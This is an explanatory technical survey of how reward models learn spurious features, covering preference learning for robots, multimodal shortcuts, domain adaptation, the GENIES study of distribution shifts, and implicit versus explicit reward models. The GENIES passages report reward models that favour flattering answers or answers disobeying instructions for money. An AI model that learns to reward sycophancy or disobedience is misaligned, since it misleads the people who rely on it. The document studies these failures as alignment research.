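Both φ∥ and φ⊥ contribute to the score. Training adjusts the network so that the contribution of φ∥ explains the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the contribution of φ⊥ to be equal for the preferred and rejected recordings, so that only the stated reason distinguishes them. Without any constraint on φ⊥, average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87% to 73% in a test with two tasks and numerical inputs.

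The method worked best with images. When one network learned all four tasks, reasons raised its accuracy on swapped colours from 53% to 96% for picking and from 59% to 98% for pulling. The gains were smaller with numbers, and reasons slightly lowered the network's accuracy on pulling. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on picking with numbers was 78%, compared with 54% for the single-task model without reasons. Hwang and colleagues also tested background colour as the misleading cue in two pushing tasks. After they swapped the backgrounds, ordinary single-task models scored 23% and 11%, while the less strict version of their method scored 79% and 90%.

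This method requires someone to name the intended feature but not the spurious one. A stated reason may not be enough by itself, though. If a network learns a single task in which the larger cube is always red, it can represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy the whole training objective. In all of these colour tests, the cue was reversed between tasks. A shared direction for "larger" then has to work for red cubes in some tasks and blue cubes in others, which makes colour a poor substitute for size. Varied tasks help even without reasons. Training on four tasks instead of one raised the image model's accuracy on swapped colours from 17% to 53% for picking and from 5% to 59% for pulling. The experiments therefore support stated reasons in combination with varied tasks. The reasons were computer-generated, and people's explanations may be less reliable.

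### Asking about the runs that break the pattern

A developer can also ask people to compare recordings that break a misleading pattern, if any are available. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this idea in six small grid worlds. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a sign of success, but the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of the training environments and varies freely in the test.

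With ordinary training, the reward model learned the spurious goal on some random seeds and not on others. Chen and colleagues' method selects the recording whose rank would be most informative about the network's weights. A person then places it among the recordings already ranked, which gives its comparison with every recording in the list. With the same number of questions, the average return in a task with lava rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The statistical evidence was weaker than this increase suggests, since each method had only five runs per task. In one task, every method did badly. A standard technique that chooses informative pairs one at a time was often no better than ordinary training.

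The method can be used without knowing which feature is spurious, but the dataset must include exceptions, such as an agent standing still away from the goal while the water is calm. The experiments used labels with little noise.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot also generates the options to compare. It starts with a person's demonstrations, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. It looks for features that the person controlled inconsistently, perhaps the distance to someone nearby, and a language model classifies some features as irrelevant, perhaps the distance to an apple. The robot treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-controlled features, makes no initial assumption about the weights of the neglected ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero.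 Its questions then focus on the neglected features and come with an explanation of which ones to consider.

In simulation, this starting point beat the standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, both the starting point and the explanations improved the learned reward. The approach requires more advance knowledge than Chen and colleagues' method, because it needs a list of candidate features and a correct judgement about which are irrelevant. It does not protect against a cue missing from the list.

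### Judging answers about images from their wording

Multimodal reward models score answers to questions about images, so the intended feature is usually whether an answer fits the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found that such models often relied on the text alone. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, each on one of three collections of comparisons. VLFeedback contains answers labelled by an AI system, POVID pairs good answers with rejected versions that have false details inserted, and RLHF-V pairs models' answers with versions corrected by people. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the collection used in training and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

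The researchers then trained copies of the reward models without images. On familiar kinds of pair, the copies were on average only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The originals lost 2.8 points when tested without images, so training with images had not made them depend on what the images showed.

POVID shows how this can happen. Inserting false details often adds descriptions unrelated to the question, and a network can learn to score these answers lower without using the image. The copy trained on POVID without images was 99.5% accurate on new POVID pairs. The model trained with images scored 100% on those pairs but 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly below chance. The text-only copies remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so length was not the main cue. The amount of data also mattered little, since cutting VLFeedback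 from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on the other collections only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

To measure reliance on text, Li and colleagues define Shortcut-Failure Degradation. For each reward model, they train a text-only copy on the same data and apply it to a different collection. This divides the new pairs into those that the copy ranks correctly and those that it gets wrong. The measure is

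SFD = (full model's accuracy where the copy is right) − (full model's accuracy where the copy is wrong).

A model that ignored the shortcut and found both groups equally difficult would have an SFD near zero. Across the six combinations of training and test collections, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 percentage points and averaged 39.5. Some of this difference may not come from the shortcut, since any two models will tend to fail on pairs that are very difficult or mislabeled. The small loss of accuracy without images is more direct evidence that the full models relied on text.

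Li and colleagues' remedy, shortcut-aware training, gives more weight to pairs that the text-only copy cannot explain. It trains both networks together and multiplies the full model's loss on each pair by

weight = L_text / (L_full + L_text),

where L_text and L_full are the two networks' losses on that pair. Suppose the full model scores two answers equally, so that its loss is 0.69. If the text-only copy ranks them correctly by a gap of 3, the weight is about 0.07. If it ranks them wrongly by the same gap, the weight is about 0.81. The full model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which wording is a poor guide.

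Average accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD decreased in all six combinations. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, a policy's answers scored 43.4 without selection by a reward model. Choosing the best of 64 answers with an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing with the shortcut-aware version raised it to 44.5.

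Shortcut-aware training requires the developer to know which part of the input contains the shortcut, but not the particular phrases or details that the network exploits. The developer must also build a network that can use only that part. For misleading backgrounds, for example, Li and colleagues suggest training a copy on the backgrounds alone. The training data must also contain enough pairs in which the shortcut fails. A collection like POVID has few such pairs, because text alone gives the right answer 99.5% of the time.

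### Learning "not fruit" instead of "odd one out"

A spurious rule can also be about the subject of the training examples. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a reward model that had to identify the odd one out in a list of five foods. If every training list contains four fruits and one item from another group, "choose the item that is not a fruit" is always correct. The researchers trained the model on lists with four items from one group (fruits, vegetables, desserts, sauces or snacks) and tested it on lists with four from another.

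Suppose a network has learned exactly "not fruit" and is then given lists of four snacks and one other item. The other item should be a fruit in a quarter of the lists, and in those the rule excludes the correct answer. The remaining lists contain no fruit, so the network picks at random from all five items. Its expected accuracy is 3/4 × 1/5 = 15%, slightly below the 20% for random guessing.

The measured average over all 20 combinations of training and test groups was 31.8%, so the networks had not all learned this strict rule. Wu and Choudhury conclude that the networks had probably learned "not the source category", where the source category is the group used in training. A looser version of that rule, "least like a fruit", could explain some of the variation between groups. Networks trained on fruits scored 65% on vegetables and 9% on snacks. In a list of four vegetables and a dessert,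 the dessert is probably the item least like a fruit, so the rule gives the right answer. In a list of four snacks and a vegetable, the vegetable is probably the item most like a fruit, so the rule wrongly picks a snack. If this explanation is correct, even the 65% score is not good evidence that the networks had learned to compare the items.

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, also uses unlabelled target data, which comes from the new conditions where the reward model will be used. One part of the network learns preferences from the labelled source data. Another part, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the network's internal representations of source and target examples. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. The underlying language model learns to reduce this distance while it learns the preferences. Features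 that separate fruit lists from snack lists then become less useful, and the score is more likely to depend on features common to both.

In the food task, DIAL raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 55.9% and improved all 20 combinations. The gains were smaller in more realistic settings. When the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. When the labels covered short fragments of arguments and the test used whole student essays, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on labelled essays. Wu and Choudhury also used a policy's latest answers as the unlabelled examples and updated the reward model after each round of policy training. In a test of when to refuse requests, this policy improved faster and did better on new prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model.

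DIAL needs examples of the new conditions but no description of the spurious feature. However, matching the two clouds of points does not guarantee that preferred answers in one are matched with preferred answers in the other. In Wu and Choudhury's example, every source list contains fruits and one vegetable, and every target list contains vegetables and one fruit. The network could make the two sets of lists look alike overall while still scoring vegetables above fruits, which would be right for every source list and wrong for every target list. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, so that no rule about a particular food group can fit all the lists.

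## A language reward model tested on 69 changes of task

In most of the robot and image experiments, researchers suspected a particular cue and built the test around it. Picking a cue to test is harder for language reward models, because the base model has already learned many features from its training text, and any of them might fit the comparisons. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested such models on 69 distribution shifts in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, then tried to work out which feature the models had learned.

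The intended feature in all 69 cases is instruction-following, which the paper defines as reliably avoiding egregious violations of an instruction under any commonsense reading of it. The underlying concern is answers that people cannot check, such as research by an AI system more capable than its supervisors. Nobody can measure a reward model's accuracy on such answers, so the paper uses changes of task that resemble the problem but have known correct answers, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

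### Extreme shifts and probing shifts

Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a base model that Meta released in early 2023. Clymer and colleagues turned it into a reward model in the usual way, with a randomly initialised last layer. They trained it on about 650 source examples with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The "extreme" shifts make the target data look very different from the source data but aren't designed to expose a particular mistake. For example, a reward model trained to judge answers to Python programming problems has to judge answers about US history, or one trained on easy puzzles has to judge hard ones. Other shifts change the language from English to Spanish, or change the task from answering history questions to writing a history textbook.

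Each "probing" shift tests for a suspected error. Some check for human-like failings, such as believing common misconceptions, flattering the user or disobeying an instruction for money. Others reverse a cue from training. In one, the better answer is always the shorter one in the source set and the longer one in the target set.

ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets entirely and parts of another 33, usually the worse answers. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. Agreement was only 61% for a dataset whose labels record which of two comments on a Reddit debating forum received more votes, so low accuracy on that target is weak evidence of what a reward model learned.

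### Elicitation and differential elicitation

A reward model trained on English might fail in Spanish only because the base model knows little Spanish. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues compare three accuracies on the target data:

- S, the accuracy of the reward model trained on source data
- T, the best accuracy they could reach by training on target data, which stands in for what the base model is capable of
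- Z, the accuracy of a "zero-shot" rule that uses no comparisons and picks whichever answer has the lower perplexity.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the rule averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. If the average is L, the perplexity is e^(−L), so predictable text has low perplexity. The two scores are then

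elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

The model trained on Python problems and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had S = 0.588, Z = 0.407 and T = 0.939. Its elicitation is 0.588/0.939 = 63%, and its differential elicitation is (0.588 − 0.407)/0.939 = 19%. The table shows the same calculations for four more shifts for which the paper gives all three accuracies.

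| Source → target | S | Z | T | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python → common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 63% | 19% |
| Python → requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 45% | 25% |
| Mathematics → rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% | −3% |
| Visual pattern puzzles → trick questions | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 13% | −24% |
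| Visual pattern puzzles → flattery of the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% | 44% |

Neither score is easy to interpret alone. Elicitation counts lucky guesses, so a coin flip would get 53% on the first row. Differential elicitation can look good even when the reward model does worse than a coin flip, if the perplexity rule does even worse, as in the second row.

T is also an imperfect measure of what the base model could already do, because training on target data can teach a new skill. LLaMA-7B reached 99% on a set of ordering puzzles after such training, and Clymer and colleagues suspect it had learned a procedure for solving them. For some targets, including the flattery tests, they removed giveaway prompts before measuring T.

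### What the models got right and wrong

The model trained on Python problems reached 84% accuracy on US history (an appendix gives 90%), an elicitation of 87%. Trained on easy visual puzzles, LLaMA-30B reached 75% on much harder ones. On their own, these results would suggest that a few hundred comparisons had taught the model to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

Results on the probing shifts contradict this. The same Python-trained model fell to 59% on common misconceptions and 42% when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. Average elicitation was 53% across all the probing shifts, compared with 85% for the extreme ones.

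The best-known failure involves instructions that offer money for disobeying them. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. After training on a mixture of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions, LLaMA-30B chose the disobedient answer in about half of the pairs. Its differential elicitation on this test was 0.02, the same as for random guessing. Clymer and colleagues report that the model preferred blatantly disobedient answers, but their detailed results show that it favoured neither obedience nor disobedience. Training on the target data instead brought accuracy to 92%.

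The failure was much more one-sided when the instruction asked for a wrong answer to a science question. Solving the formula for S gives an accuracy of about 10% for the model trained on Alpaca and MMLU, so it picked the factually correct answer roughly nine times in ten. In ordinary training data, the correct answer is also the one that follows the instruction. When the two conflicted, this model relied on correctness, or on something close to it such as sounding helpful.

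The source data made a large difference on one test of flattery. The model trained on visual puzzles scored 94%, and the one trained on Alpaca and MMLU scored about 42% by the same calculation. Both started from LLaMA-30B, so the base model alone cannot explain the preference for flattering answers.

A few exceptions in the training data were sometimes enough to change the result. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 1% of the Alpaca and MMLU examples with examples from the flattery test, accuracy on that test rose sharply. The preference for shorter answers was harder to remove. The model trained on pairs in which the shorter answer always won chose the shorter answer almost every time in the reversed test, and it still did badly when 10% of the training examples broke the pattern. Its training loss was close to zero by then, and they suggest that it may have memorised the exceptions instead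 of unlearning the rule. That would be consistent with the Bradley–Terry gradient, which shrinks for pairs already ranked correctly.

### Larger models

The experiments compared base models with 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on the extreme shifts rose with model size, and it rose faster than the perplexity rule's accuracy. Average accuracy on the probing shifts did not improve with size.

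Small models' accuracies were nonetheless good predictors of which shifts would be difficult for LLaMA-30B. Across the 69 shifts, the correlation with LLaMA-30B's accuracies was 0.95 for the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.90 for the 7-billion model and 0.74 for the 3-billion model. All of these models date from 2023 and their sizes span only about a factor of ten, so neither trend is a safe guide to the far stronger base models of 2026.

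### Did the reward model learn to prefer low perplexity?

Clymer and colleagues found that the reward model tended to do well on the same shifts as the perplexity rule, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies. LLaMA-30B agreed with the rule on 70% of target examples, more often than it chose the correct answer (66%). On most shifts, it was also less accurate on the examples that the rule got wrong than on the target set as a whole.

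This needs an explanation because nothing in the reward model's design favours predictable text. A language model writing an answer tends to produce likely words, but the reward model's last layer starts with random weights. Training it with the labels for good and bad answers swapped would have produced the opposite scores.

T was close to 100% on most shifts and had almost no correlation with the reward model's accuracy (below 0.07). This suggests that the mistakes both made were not due to pairs being too hard for the base model.

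Another possible explanation is that the reward model learned perplexity as a spurious feature. Wrong answers are often less predictable because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Picking the lower-perplexity answer was correct on 78% of the source data for extreme shifts and 67% for probing shifts, so the model could have learned this pattern in training.

If so, the source data should matter. Suppose the rule is right on 95% of the pairs in one source set and 55% in another. Training on the first gives the network a strong reason to use perplexity, and training on the second gives it almost none. The first network should therefore share many more of the rule's mistakes on new tasks. To test this, Clymer and colleagues measured the overlap in errors on each target set:

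overlap = (examples both get wrong) / (examples at least one gets wrong).

The correlation between this overlap and the rule's accuracy on the source data was only 0.2. The reward models shared the rule's mistakes almost regardless of how accurate the rule was on their training data, which is hard to explain if they had learned to use perplexity from that data.

The test is fairly weak because the overlap depends on how many mistakes there are as well as on whether they have a common cause. If the model and the rule each fail on 20% of examples for unrelated reasons, the expected overlap is 11%, and if each fails on 60%, it is 43%. Differences in the difficulty of the target sets could therefore hide an effect of the source data. The source data also varied less than the number of shifts suggests, since at least 19 of them used the same mixture of Alpaca and MMLU.

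Two further results support the same conclusion. Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on source sets where the perplexity rule was wrong more often than right. A network that learned from perplexity should then prefer unlikely answers, and its accuracy on new tasks should fall as the rule's accuracy rises. They found no visible correlation in either direction. They caution that many of these source sets were narrow and the same words recurred in the preferred answers, so the network may have used those words instead. The second result is that larger models shared more of the rule's mistakes, whereas one would expect a more capable network to rely less on a rough proxy.

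### Predictable text in the labels and in later models

The labels themselves can favour predictable text when they come from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. They then fitted the model

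reward = true usefulness + α · log(probability of the answer under a base model) + noise.

A positive α means that raters favour more predictable answers when usefulness is equal. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a standard error or margin of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an α of 0.57 gives an answer a 64% chance of being preferred to an equally useful one if its average log-probability per token is higher by 1, meaning its perplexity is 2.7 times lower.

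Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people's preference for familiar text. But equally correct answers can differ in quality, and predictable ones may also be clearer or better organised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that text sampled to be improbable is often defective and that quality falls at both extremes of likelihood. A reward model that favours predictable text may therefore be reproducing its labels accurately, and some of that preference may be justified.

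Even a modest preference can have a large effect on a policy. Standard RLHF penalises drift from the base model with strength β. When several answers are equally useful, the best policy raises their base-model probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, two answers with base probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%. A smaller β shifts the policy further towards the more typical answer.

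Reward models also show some preference for text from the model family they were built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had several language models write answers and found that reward models ranked their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. This held after separating the reward models by training data, so the preference may come partly from the base model. Fein and colleagues looked at whether reward scores correlate with how likely an answer is under one particular language model relative to a panel of them. This relative likelihood accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4% to 16% for individual models. However, their measure removes whatever makes an answer predictable to every model, and the GENIES results concern that general predictability.

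Language models that give their judgments in words show a similar pattern. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) tested three such models as critics of mathematical solutions, and all three were more likely to call a solution wrong when they assigned its wording a low probability. Training a model to be an assistant seems to contribute little to this pattern. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that such training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge.

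### Features that are common in pretraining text

Clymer and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the network when it learns to score answers. Internet text includes writing by many helpful, agreeable people who share common misconceptions, and a base model has to represent such people to predict what they write. When a few hundred comparisons fit both "follows the instruction" and "sounds like a helpful person", the reward model may learn the second because the base model already represents it strongly. Text in that voice also has low perplexity, so the reward model's scores would resemble those of the perplexity rule even though it doesn't use perplexity.

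This would explain why the source data had so little influence on the shared errors. But Clymer and colleagues did not measure or vary how common any feature was in LLaMA's pretraining text, and they describe their evidence as weak. The two very different scores on flattery also show that the source data can override any such tendency.

A direct test must vary the pretraining text and keep the later training the same. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) does this with language models in a synthetic world, where each of 96 combinations of domain and task has two variants of behaviour. Variant 2 made up between 32.5% and 100% of the pretraining data. The experimenters trained every model to produce variant 1 in all 96 cases, then retrained it on variant 2 in one case to see how far the change would spread. For a hard task, the spread to other cases, as a share of the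 change in the retrained case, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as variant 2 became more common in pretraining. More exposure did not have this effect for an easy task. Frequency in pretraining can therefore affect what a model generalises, but these models produced text rather than scoring it.

Other experiments suggest that how a base model represents a feature matters, as well as how often the feature appeared. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. If a linear probe (a weighted sum of a model's activations) could already answer one kind of question, new relations built on those answers generalised better after further training. When the trained models made mistakes, their wrong answers often matched those of the probe fitted before training. The models would show this pattern if they relied on the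 features that were easiest to read from the base model's activations.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found something similar in policies trained on narrow harmful examples (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). The activations that a test question produced before this training could predict how badly the policy would answer it afterwards. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), only 5.4% of pretraining runs led to good generalisation, and neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar data identified them. A probe of the pretrained models identified them better, and about a quarter of the runs it ranked in the top tenth generalised well. Copying a good run's internal representation into a poor one improved generalisation, but copying its behaviour did not.

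Overall frequency may also be too crude a measure because two checkpoints from the same run could make different features salient, despite having seen almost the same text. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes language models that switch abruptly during pretraining between favoring what sounds true and favoring what is true, depending on the current training data.

### Seven ways of using the source data

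Clymer and colleagues also asked whether another training method would make the reward model rely on the intended feature. They built the GENIES benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which standard training did badly. A method may use only the source data and must judge target examples one at a time, so it cannot look for patterns across the target set. A method that matched T on every shift would gain about 48% in differential elicitation.

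| Method | How it uses the source data | Differential elicitation | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | Compares average activations for good and bad answers | 12% | 86% |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (better of two prompts) | Makes a similar comparison in other parts of the network | 9% | 84% |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | Compares activations after "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the answer follows the instruction | 9% | 85% |
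| Contrast Consistent Search | Looks for a direction that treats "yes" and "no" as opposites, without using labels | 4% | 53% |
| LoRA | Adjusts a small set of added weights | 4% | 94% |
| Few-shot prompting | Puts five source examples in the prompt | 1% | 61% |
| Prompt tuning | Learns a prompt made of numbers instead of words | −1% | 84% |

LoRA was the most accurate method without a shift but gained only 4% on the benchmark, where random guessing scored −1%. Across all the probing shifts, it gained 9%, compared with 8% for random guessing. Its advantage over guessing was largest on the extreme shifts, where it gained 7% and guessing lost 24%.

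Mass Mean Shift gained the most, but it was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. More than half of its lead over LoRA comes from the test that reverses the link between length and quality, where it scored 0.63, compared with 0.00 for LoRA and 0.52 for random guessing. The method largely removed the reliance on length but did not replace it with a reliable cue. It also improved on LoRA in other ways, including on flattery, and its predicted probabilities were somewhat closer to its actual accuracy.

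A general direction for truth or obedience remains hard to find in a more recent model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes to detect truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe was nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on, but probes trained on other kinds of falsehood failed to detect sycophantic lies. One probe scored 0.28 on unfamiliar data, where 0.5 is chance, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. The model therefore had a general direction for truth, but the probes trained on narrower data did not find it.

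## Reward read from hidden representations or from token probabilities

Most of the reward models described so far consist of a base model with a new last layer that outputs the score. A language model can also score an answer without that layer, using the probability it assigns to the answer's text. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) find that the two designs can rely on different features even after the same training.

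An explicit reward model has the extra layer and computes

explicit score = u·h(x, y),

where u is the new layer's list of weights and h(x, y) is the base model's list of numbers for the prompt x and the answer y, called the hidden representation. An implicit reward model computes

implicit score = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model now gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it, and β is a positive constant. An answer that has become twice as likely scores β ln 2, and one whose probability has not changed scores zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training a policy straight from comparisons, fits this score to the data, so every DPO policy is also an implicit reward model. The same formula can compare two base models.

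Both designs can use the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss and base model. If they then rank new answers differently, the difference must come from how they compute the score.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found such a difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on several preference collections, using three base models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training collection, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other collections, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, though by only 3% on average and 7% at most. A small policy's answers beat GPT-4's in 13.9% of comparisons after two rounds of further training on labels from an explicit model, and in 11.1% when the labels came from an implicit model.

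### How one training step changes a third answer's score

Suppose a training step uses a single pair of answers, A and B, and people preferred A. The step also changes the scores of answers outside the pair, and these changes determine how the model generalises. To simplify the algebra, Razin and colleagues freeze the hidden representations and train only the last layer.

In an explicit model, the step adds ηg(h_A − h_B) to the weights u. Here η is the learning rate and g is the factor 1 − σ(gap) from the Bradley–Terry gradient. The score of a third answer C therefore changes by

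ηg · h_C·(h_A − h_B).

C's reward rises if its hidden representation has a larger dot product with A's than with B's. The words in C affect the reward only through that representation. If the base model represents two paraphrases in nearly the same way, a training step that raises the reward of one raises the reward of the other by nearly the same amount.

An implicit model has a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of a token's weights with the hidden representation of the preceding text gives the token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, the answers A and B are single tokens, and the step adds ηgβh to A's weights and subtracts it from B's, where h is the hidden representation of the prompt. The weights of all other tokens stay the same, including those of a token that means the same as A.

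In a toy example of this effect, a prompt asks whether someone agrees with a statement, and the only possible answers are "yes", "certainly", "nope" and "no", each with a starting probability of 25%. The explicit model's hidden representation is a single number for how strongly an answer agrees. Both models train on one comparison, in which "yes" beats "no", until "yes" scores 2 points higher than "no". With β = 1, the results are as follows.

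| Answer | Hidden representation | Explicit score | New probability in the implicit model | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 53.4% | 0.76 |
| certainly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19.7% | −0.24 |
| nope | −0.9 | −0.9 | 19.7% | −0.24 |
| no | −1.0 | −1.0 | 7.2% | −1.24 |

The two models have the same training loss. The explicit model has learned to score agreement, so it scores "certainly" almost as high as "yes". In the implicit model, "certainly" has lost probability to "yes" and has the same score as "nope". For a small training step, the change in the score of "certainly" is proportional to the probability of "no" minus the probability of "yes". The score therefore hardly changes at first, while "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and falls once "yes" becomes more likely.

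Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all answers are one token long and the hidden representations stay fixed, an implicit model's accuracy on answers that never appeared in training remains at 50%, however long it trains and however good the representations are. An explicit model can rank such answers correctly because its weights converge on the direction that separates the preferred and rejected training answers by the widest margin. It ranks every new pair correctly if this direction also separates that pair correctly.

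For longer answers, the change in C's score adds up a term for every pairing of a token in C with a token in A, then subtracts the corresponding terms for B. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient

ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + s.

Here p is the probability of C's token in A's context, q is the probability of A's token in C's context, and s measures the overlap between the model's predictions in the two contexts. Suppose the model assigns 40% probability each to "yes" and "certainly" in both contexts, and spreads the rest over many other words. The overlap s is then about 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If both answers use "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52, and raising A also raises C. If C uses "certainly" instead, ρ is −0.48, and raising A lowers C. When two words are easily interchangeable, raising the probability of one tends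 to lower the probability of the other, so this effect can be strongest between close paraphrases.

Training usually changes the hidden representations too, which adds terms to the derivation that are hard to interpret. The derivation therefore predicts a tendency, which Razin and colleagues tested by training all of the models' weights.

### Agreement in different words

Their first test resembles the toy example. The prompts ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. Every preferred answer agrees, using one of four phrasings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and every rejected answer disagrees, as in "My judgement: no". The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, using four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. They then replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean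 toward nope".

Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

An implicit model with no information about the new words would score about 50%, so something must have reversed its ranking. The wording of the phrases may explain the reversal. Both agreeing paraphrases start with "My", as do half of the original disagreeing answers, while the disagreeing paraphrases start with "I". Training against "My judgement: no" makes "My" less likely as the first word, which lowers the score of "My response would be certainly". Competition between words such as "yes" and "certainly" could also lower that score. The experiment is strong evidence that the implicit models relied on particular tokens, but a different set of paraphrases might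 have produced a much less extreme figure.

### New wording and new subjects

A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, again with three seeds each. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The two kinds fitted the training data about equally well, with over 99% accuracy.

Each test set had 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 produced three of the sets by paraphrasing the UltraFeedback test answers or translating them into French or Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 kept the original meaning. The other sets contained mathematics and code from RewardBench, a benchmark, and RewardMATH, a collection of mathematical solutions. The last column counts the wins among the 18 combinations of language model and seed, treating accuracies within 1% of each other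 as ties.

| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins / ties / implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 / 3 / 2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 / 2 / 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 / 0 / 14 |
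| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 / 4 / 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 / 5 / 13 |

The explicit models did better whenever the test covered the same subject matter as the training data, and the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models rely more on wording.

The accuracies in the table support this less directly than the wins do. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit models. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models but only 3 to 4 for the implicit models. The implicit models did worse on reworded answers mainly because they were already 10.6 points behind on the original ones. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, since new answers to new prompts also differ in wording from the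 training answers. This fits their theory, but Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data. One possible reason is that Razin and colleagues made five passes over a small sample, while Lin and colleagues made only one or two over their data. A small sample leaves more of the test vocabulary unseen, which should hurt an implicit model more than an explicit one.

A second round of training, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, avoids this difficulty because the two kinds of model scored almost the same on new pairs from that collection (97.1% for the explicit models and 97.2% for the implicit models). On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. Razin and colleagues count this as a change of wording because both collections contain mathematical solutions. However, neither collection is a paraphrase of the other, so they may differ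 in other ways.

The implicit models scored 73.7% on these same mathematics pairs after training on general conversation. Training on mathematics instead made them 22 points worse at judging mathematics from a new source, while the explicit models improved from 51.3% to 98.8%. We would expect this if the implicit models had learned expressions peculiar to RewardMATH.

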